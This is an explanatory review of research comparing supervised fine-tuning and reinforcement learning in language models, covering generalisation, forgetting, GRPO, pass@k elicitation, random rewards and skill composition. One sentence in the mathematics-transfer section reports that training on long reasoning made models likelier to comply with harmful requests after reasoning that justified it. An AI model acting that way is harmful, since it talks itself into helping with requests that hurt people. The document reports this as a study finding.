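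The figures for new navigation commands count single steps, not whole routes. SFT lowered every score while RL raised them all, but by widely varying amounts. After RL, the model still failed on 85% of the text hands with new card values. The last row covers only 18 routes, and its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of them, so the drop after SFT is a single route. In the card game with images, SFT also scored lower than RL under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings did not raise its score much above 30%.

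Much of the RL gain in the card game depended on retries. RL improved the score under the new rule by about six points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but by only about half a point when it had one. To test whether SFT lowered the score only because its data lacked retries, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned on examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. The score under the new rule still fell, and they attributed the drop to SFT itself rather than its data.

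They also found that RL worked only after SFT. When they applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed. Given one hand of cards, the model started writing a Python program to search for a solution and ran out of space before giving an equation, so the checker had nothing to reward. An initial round of SFT fixed the output format. But too much SFT was harmful. When SFT had already reduced a navigation model's accuracy on the new commands to below 1%, RL could not restore it. Other models may not need SFT, since DeepSeek had trained a stronger one with RL alone.

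### The two gradients

For a prompt x with the demonstration y*, SFT moves the weights in the direction

g_SFT = ∇ log π_θ(y* | x)

RL instead maximises the expected reward, Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y). Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, its direction is

g_RL = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ], with y sampled from π_θ

where A is again the advantage. (Subtracting the average reward does not change the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own samples.)

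Both directions contain the same term, ∇ log π. In SFT the response comes from a demonstration and is always treated as good. In RL the model generates the response, which becomes more or less likely depending on its score. If the demonstration for the hand above is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, SFT raises the probability of exactly that string, even if the model would have written 10 × 3 − 1 × 6. RL reinforces either version when the model produces it.

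Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that SFT amounts to RL with a badly chosen reward. The SFT direction can indeed be written as an average over the model's own samples:

g_SFT = E[ (1[y = y*] / π_θ(y|x)) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be treated as reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, equal to one divided by the probability the model assigns to that copy. A demonstration with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a reward of 1,000, so the least likely text influences training most. A proposed correction multiplies the loss on each token by that token's probability. It requires changing one line of code and reportedly gives better results than ordinary SFT in mathematics and coding.

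### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of the failure in the data instead. They trained Llama and Qwen models on 10,000 of the original card-game demonstrations and reproduced the failure. They then gave the models prompts that stated a new rule but scored the answers by the old one. The Llama model scored 68% on this fake test, close to its 71% under the training rule, so it was evidently still playing well by the old rule regardless of the prompt. The Qwen model fitted this explanation less well, scoring 1% on the fake test and 23% when face cards counted as 5.

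They attribute this to the rule never varying in training, which meant the model could succeed without using that part of the prompt. They tried two remedies: varying the values of the face cards, with the values stated in each prompt, and including written reasoning in the demonstrations. The table shows the Llama model's success rates.

| Training | Face cards 10 | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
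|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules was enough when the new values were small. On the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which also involves larger numbers, almost all of the improvement came from reasoning. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, varied training mattered more than reasoning when the commands were renamed. Models trained on answers alone scored zero, and giving the four directions random names during training raised the score to between 84% and 92%.

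The experiment also helps address a possible flaw in the original study. That paper's sample prompts give the new card values in the task description, but the line about the output format still counts face cards as 10. If the real test prompts contained the same contradiction, it could partly explain the SFT model's mistake. Lin and colleagues used a template that gives the same rule in both places, and training on answers alone still failed.

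Their results do not show that demonstrations can replace rewards. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen model already trained with RL on the same task, and the researchers kept only its correct solutions. The RL comparison was also weak in places. On Sokoban, the Llama model reached only 43% even in the training setting. For every method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including the changed ones, which probably inflates all the figures somewhat.

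### Transfer from mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested a larger change than a new card value: whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. Models trained with RL improved at mathematics, other reasoning tasks, and tasks that need little reasoning. SFT often made models worse at that last group. It also changed their internal representations more than RL did, and shifted the probabilities of many tokens unrelated to the task.

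Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT part with Qwen3-14B and about 20,000 mathematics solutions containing long reasoning. After one pass through the data they saw the same pattern, with better mathematics and worse instruction following. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended above those of the base model. Further runs showed how much this depended on the data:

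| Training data | MATH500 | Coding | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions to the same problems | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

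The number game is similar to the card game in that the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on demonstrations of it, with the false starts and checks left in, improved scores on graduate-level science questions by nine points, which is hard to explain as memorisation. The effect needed a capable model, though, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse on every test. Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after producing reasoning that justified doing so. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning increased compliance much less.

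Ren and colleagues tested whether the longer run helped because of repetition or simply because it had more steps. They compared two runs of 640 steps, with 32 examples per step. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), however, reports that performance outside the training distribution rose early in SFT but declined as training continued, and that later RL restored most of what the model had lost. Lin and colleagues saw a similar rise and collapse with short answers and a fixed prompt, so the best stopping point probably depends on the demonstrations.

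The amount of data can be unequal even when both methods use the same problems. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, whereas the usual SFT set had one correct solution. RL on mathematics raised a Qwen model's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one solution per problem did less well. The researchers then enlarged the SFT set in stages:

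- **Correct attempts matched.** With about 39,000 solutions, as many as RL had found, SFT came close to RL on the other tests.
- **All attempts matched.** Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers brought SFT level with RL. The researchers suggest that many of the steps in these attempts were still sound.
- **Sources mixed.** With the same number of attempts, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model, SFT did better than RL.

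Larger sets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often on other subjects. However, the best data again came mostly from an RL-trained model, and some of the benchmark differences may be due to format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1%. That is far below what guessing would score, so the scoring program probably could not parse many of its answers.

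### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model can learn a new task equally well by either method and lose different amounts of what it knew before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities considerably better than SFT at similar performance on the new task. They relate forgetting to the distance from the starting model π₀ to the new model π, measured on prompts from the new task by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

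KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log[ π₀(y) / π(y) ]

Suppose that, for the hand with the king, a starting model writes 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 with probability 0.4, 10 × 3 − 1 × 6 with probability 0.1, and something wrong otherwise. Training could make it right 90% of the time by raising the two probabilities in proportion, to 0.72 and 0.18. The divergence from the starting model is then about 0.5. If every demonstration uses the second equation, SFT might instead raise that equation's probability to 0.89 and lower the first's to 0.01. The model is again right 90% of the time, but the divergence is about 2.1. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, RL is biased towards the working solution nearest the starting model because it learns from the model's own samples, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away.

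It is less certain how well this distance predicts forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, quotes an R² of 0.96 from their experiments, meaning that the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, but the correlation across its models and datasets was only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. It estimated the distance from just 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference. It also found that SFT causes less forgetting when the demonstrations are responses that RL produced.

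### Separating the method from the data

If closeness to the model's own output matters, rewriting the demonstrations in the model's style should improve SFT. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, did this without a reward-trained model. They cut a draft solution at a random point and had the model continue it in its own words, with the expert solution in its prompt. They then kept either the new version or the old one, using a rule that favours text the model would be more likely to write without seeing the expert solution. Repeating this moved the demonstrations steadily closer to the starting model's own output.

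Karan and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on difficult mathematics problems. It scored 31.5% before training, 24.3% after ordinary SFT, 45.7% after RL and 49.5% after SFT on the rewritten solutions. Ordinary SFT on chemistry lowered the model's average on earlier abilities from 59.7% to 52.0%, while SFT on rewritten data lowered it only to 58.6%. A Qwen model trained on data rewritten for an Olmo model did worse than all the alternatives, so the benefit came from fitting the data to the model being trained, not from generally better prose. Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but left those for RL at their defaults, which somewhat favours SFT in the comparison.

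The training data therefore explains most of SFT's failure on changed rules and much of the gap in transfer from mathematics. Models trained with the same SFT loss generalised badly or well depending on whether prompts varied, whether solutions included reasoning, and how many solutions the model saw. Chu and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion from adding failed attempts, since that experiment ruled out only one kind of richer data. RL's lower rate of forgetting also seems to come largely from the source of the responses. RL still has an advantage in ordinary use, because it produces suitable responses during training, whereas SFT needs someone to prepare them.

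Some of the difference comes from the method itself. SFT cannot mark a response as bad, and its loss pulls the model hard towards unlikely text. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far each update can move the model and reports that this improves generalisation from SFT. However, limiting the model's movement is a poor substitute for better data. When Lin and colleagues penalised distance from the starting model, the strongest KL penalty cut the Llama model's card-game score under the training rule from 71% to 10%, and the model still solved only 5% of hands when face cards counted as 5.

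A method can also look better at generalising because it learned the original task better. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced an earlier result on robot control, in which RL succeeded about 75% of the time in unfamiliar scenes and SFT about 55%. In the training scenes, RL succeeded 94% of the time and SFT 78%. Both methods scored around 20 points lower in unfamiliar scenes, so most of RL's advantage was already present in the training scenes.

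Whatever reward RL uses, SFT keeps the advantage that it can learn from a solution the model would never have found. In the mathematics experiment by Karan and colleagues, the best result, 54.5%, came from SFT on the rewritten solutions followed by RL.

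## Mathematical reasoning after reward training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on olympiad-level mathematics, using 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Its success rate on new problems of the same kind rose from 10% to 25% with one attempt at each problem. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly became more reliable, which would make reward training a form of elicitation. Later experiments seem to contradict them, and odd results with random rewards have made the usual evidence for either view harder to trust.

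### One training step

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem. GRPO instead uses the average score of several sampled answers to the same problem, which takes much less computation. In each training step, as in Olmo 3, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per batch and eight answers per problem.

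GRPO calculates the advantage of each answer as

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

This formula divides by the standard deviation, unlike the one used for Olmo 3. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so a right answer gets more weight when right answers are rarer.

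GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

A group of answers that are all wrong or all right does not change the weights, because every reward equals the group's mean. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers.

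*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this discards hard problems in particular and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups. With 64 attempts per group, it would still fail all of them in 27% of groups.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k of models before and after reward training, with k as high as 1,024. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Other groups had already trained these base models with rewards, without supervised fine-tuning first. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues also tested coding and problems with images, using starting models that were already instruction-tuned. Both versions of a model got the same prompt,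 without solved examples.

With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better. As the number of attempts (k) increased, the base models overtook them, usually after tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them too.

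A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross.

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With a hundred attempts, both models are almost certain to solve A. The base model also has an 87% chance of solving B, but more attempts never help the trained model with that problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at 14 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for anyone who needs one answer and cannot check it.

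GRPO could easily produce such a change. In groups of eight attempts, the base model solves A at least once 57% of the time and B 15% of the time, so training reinforces whatever works on A nearly four times as often as whatever works on B. If B needs a different approach, that approach may become rarer. The zero in the table is an idealisation, however. A model that solved B once in a thousand attempts would have less than a 10% chance of solving it in a hundred attempts, so an experimenter would probably record the problem as lost.

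Lucky guesses could also make a base model look capable at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without reasoning, which left 18 of 30 problems. Of the hard problems in this set, the base model had a valid derivation for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six.

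These checks were perhaps a little lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about 900 residents and the four items they own. The model sets up the right equation after several failed attempts, then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The model did more than guess, but a strict examiner would not accept the working. Coding tests are harder to pass by luck, and the curves crossed there as well.

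A model's average score can fall after training even if it solves some new problems, so Yue and colleagues listed which problems each version solved. On AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems.

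They then followed one GRPO run in more detail, using 2,000 training problems and 821 new ones from the same source.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 16 points on the problems it was practising but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Part of the narrowing therefore seems to come from repeating a small set of problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model.

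Yue and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Five alternative algorithms gave much the same result as GRPO. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to match the variety of the base model's output, helped a little but did not close the gap. Using 32 answers per problem instead of 8 also improved pass@k slightly. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. They conclude that the fine-tuned model had learned new reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1.

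The evidence is strong that these runs mostly made existing abilities reliable. Experiments of this size cannot support the broader conclusion that the base model sets an upper bound on what reward training can achieve.

### Rewards early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with GRPO, with SFT, or with SFT followed by GRPO, on problems similar to those in GSM8K.

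Reward training raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% at a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, and pass@8 and pass@32 rose as well. From 10 billion tokens on, reward training alone matched SFT followed by reward training, although it showed the model no worked solutions. On six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reward training barely changed them.

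Bansal and colleagues call a rise in pass@k at large k *expansion*, and a rise in pass@1 without expansion *sharpening*. They saw sharpening only when reward training followed SFT. SFT first raised pass@32 considerably, and reward training then lowered it slightly. Their explanation is that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so reward training only refines them.

This cannot fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to rewards. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, while the curves in the earlier study often crossed only at higher values. A rise in pass@32 is compatible with elicitation. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem once in 200 attempts. It has a 15% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, and if training raises the success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 97%. The model has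 "expanded" by this measure, although it could already solve the problem. To show acquisition, the researchers would have to sample the early checkpoints hundreds or thousands of times.

The earliest gains were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending only on the random seed. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that succeeded. At 4 billion tokens, a failed run and a successful one had almost the same training reward, so the failure was not visible in the reward curve.

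On harder problems in the style of MATH, the contest mathematics benchmark, reward training alone did worse than SFT. A model with 4 billion weights started with higher scores but gained no more from reward training than the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reward training, which then matched SFT on one solution per problem. Sampling more answers did not have this effect. In a separate experiment, groups of 5 and 64 answers gave about the same final scores.

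Even in the study most favourable to reward training, exposure largely determined how much rewards could improve the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern, first in chess and then in a mathematics model with 1 billion weights. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster under reward training and reached higher scores.

### Which behaviours the rewards amplify

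Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could observe this selection because they had chosen all the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models with rewards for correct answers to GSM8K problems, mostly using PPO.

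A small model pretrained on all three sets at first mixed the formats. Within one pass through the GSM8K problems, it wrote almost everything in the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats, kept pass@64 stable and gave about the same pass@1.

Reward training usually moved a model towards the format in which it was most accurate, but not always. One small model at first wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and reward training moved it to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mixture of formats but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1, which was less accurate, and its overall score fell. The larger model moved to ordinary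 language, even though that was its rarest format at the start and it was more accurate in TinyGSM. The outcome is difficult to predict from the reward alone because it depends so much on the pretraining mixture and model size.

Besides selecting a format, reward training on GSM8K raised the larger models' scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, although none of the reward training used MATH problems. The gain was about 10 points for models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2, which has many problems modelled on MATH, and about 5 for a model with only TinyGSM. These gains are evidence of transfer, but the models with the larger gain had already been trained on similar problems during pretraining.

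In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning habits instead of formats. They trained two models with 3 billion weights each, a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same reward training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama 30%.

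Before reward training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, then repeated the reward training. Llama then did as well as Qwen. The fine-tuning worked equally well when the solutions showed these habits but reached wrong answers. Solutions filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so longer answers alone did not cause the improvement.

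Reward training then strengthened checking and backtracking. When the examples had also included setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target, reward training suppressed those two habits.

The researchers got a similar improvement with text from outside the game. They selected web pages about mathematics in which these habits appeared, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Training on a control set of the same size, with few such habits, gave little benefit. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine whether reward training succeeds. It is less clear evidence about ordinary exposure, because the larger model's rewriting turned the web pages into something close to demonstrations.

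### Random rewards and familiar tests

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

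The result is puzzling because a random advantage is as likely to be positive as negative for any answer, so without clipping the updates should cancel on average. One explanation is that clipping stops them from cancelling. When ε is 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits only the updates that lower this token's probability, whereas a rare token can reach both limits. Random rewards may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of computer code, a habit that helps it with mathematics.

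*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* also cites improvements in models outside the Qwen family and a calculation that the effect of clipping is too small to guide learning. On this account, the improvements depend on how strong the model was to begin with.

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment and again found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped this Qwen model but not a Llama one. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)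 proposes that bad rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

The prompt may also account for some of the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, putting problems in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base models' scores. If an unfamiliar format lowers the starting score, almost any training that gets the model used to the format will look like a gain in reasoning. Yue and colleagues' Qwen model rose from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 in 150 steps. They note that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses to their prompts, so some of that gain probably has nothing to do with mathematics.

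*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much ability a model has before it is told which answers are right. In one test, an OLMo 2 model was trained on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results differed sharply. The same happened with Qwen and Llama models. The paper suggests that an instruction can draw out behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce. The size of the improvement would therefore indicate how much ability the model already had.

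These results weaken any claim that rests on Qwen models and MATH-500 alone. Contamination can favour either side of the dispute. It can make reward training look useful when it only restores memorised answers, but it can also inflate a base model's pass@256, since a memorised answer needs to appear only once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues' coding results are probably less affected by contamination, because they include problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

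Training data can also resemble a test without containing it. Bansal and colleagues added mathematics to pretraining, including more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, and measured the benefit on MATH. Their finding that data matters more than model size may therefore hold mainly for data that closely matches the test.

### A thousand worked solutions

If much of the ability is already present, a few demonstrations might bring it out as well as rewards do. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it was about to stop, they could add the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work and correct a mistake. The resulting model scored up to 27% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on contest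 mathematics.

Lengthening the reasoning this way raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a difference of about two of the contest's 30 problems. In the doctoral dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) takes the success of such a small dataset as a sign that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights.

That is plausible, but the starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so its skill cannot be credited to pretraining alone. A thousand long solutions also contain far more information than a thousand right-or-wrong verdicts. As with the fine-tuning experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues, the scores alone cannot establish whether training drew out existing skills or added new ones.

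### Frontier systems in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small, with between 150 million and 32 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama models date from 2024. The reward training was also small in scale. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems in their own runs, whereas Olmo 3's reward training used about 105,000 prompts. Bansal and colleagues describe a test at frontier scale as essential future work.

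The findings that depend on how GRPO works should apply to larger models, because they also have to produce a success before GRPO can reinforce it. The point at which a base model overtakes its trained version may differ, because it depends on the problems, the length of training and the pretraining data. Developers of the leading closed systems generally do not let outsiders sample their base models, so independent researchers cannot repeat the comparison on them.

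Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no obvious limit in games such as Go, where systems have improved far beyond their starting point. They think language is harder because there are far more possible responses, and because a model that departs from its pretrained patterns mostly produces nonsense. To get past the limit in language models, they suggest better exploration and training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns.

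A base model's success rate can also change during training. Suppose a solution requires two steps, and the model independently gets each right once in a hundred attempts. It will find the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for rewards to have much effect. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until the model gets each right half the time, it will find the whole solution in one attempt out of four. Experiments that control which operations models already know can test whether they combine skills this way.

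## Combining operations the model already knows

Suppose a model has learned two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. F turns 58214 into 82145, and G turns 82145 into 12145, because 8 + 3 is 11. A model that has practised F and G separately may still be unable to apply G to the result of F. With invented tasks like this, experimenters know which operations and combinations a model has practised, so they can check whether reward training added an ability. This check doesn't work with contest mathematics, because a base model's pretraining data may have included almost any method.

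### Nested string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 Python functions that alter strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another appends the string's mirror image, so together they turn "aab" into "ab" and then "abba". Training had two stages:

1. A Llama model with 8 billion weights solved problems with one function each, with the definition in its prompt. The researchers kept correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to store each function in its weights.
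2. The model practised on problems that gave only the functions' names. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and kept combinations of the others for the test.

In the second stage, some copies of the model trained with rewards for correct answers. Another copy went through several rounds of *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model attempts problems and then trains on its own correct solutions.

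| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rewards, two functions | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |

After practicing on single functions, the model scored about 90% on them but had hardly learned to combine them. Practice on combinations of two functions also raised its score on combinations of four, from 1% to about 15%.

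The poor result of rejection fine-tuning is surprising because, like RL, it trains the model on its own responses, and this accounted for much of RL's advantage over demonstrations in experiments on card games and mathematics. But RL also makes wrong answers less likely and draws new attempts after every update. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a workshop paper on a different artificial task, reports that rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, a large share of them invalid, while RL led the model to valid procedures it could reuse.

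Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort another model's answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Before reward training, that model ignored how the functions were nested in more than half of its answers, for example by analysing only one of them. After reward training on two-function problems, it never did this, and its most common mistake was carrying out a single function incorrectly.

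They also compared pass@k before and after training on a mixture of one- and two-function problems. On the easy levels, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. With five nested functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. By this test, reward training elicited the nesting of two functions, which the starting model could already do occasionally, and taught the model longer combinations.

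The skill also transferred to Countdown, the game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. One version of the model had learned to solve two-number Countdown problems during its supervised stage, and it solved 17% of three-number problems. After reward training on nested string functions but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. Reward training on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. A model that had learned to nest functions but had no supervised training on Countdown failed completely.

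### Operations learned, combinations never rewarded

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested what a model needs before it can learn from rewards to combine F and G. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models received different kinds of supervised training, then the same 150 GRPO updates. A program checked every intermediate string, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward. The table gives each model's success rate with one attempt at each of 150 new problems, before and after reward training.

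| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

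After training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Yet none of them solved any of the 150 combined problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Training with rewards didn't help the two Qwen models, presumably because GRPO had no successes to reinforce.

A hundred worked examples of combined operations were enough to get reinforcement learning (RL) started. With 300 examples, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0 to 75%, and RL added the last 24 points. In that case the model acquired the skill through fine-tuning, and RL mainly made it reliable. RL contributed more after only 100 examples, when it raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%.

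The strict checker may account for some of the zeros. A model that has only performed one operation per prompt has never practiced writing out a chain of intermediate strings, so it could fail partly because it doesn't know what a complete solution should look like. Yuan and colleagues rewarded only the final answer.

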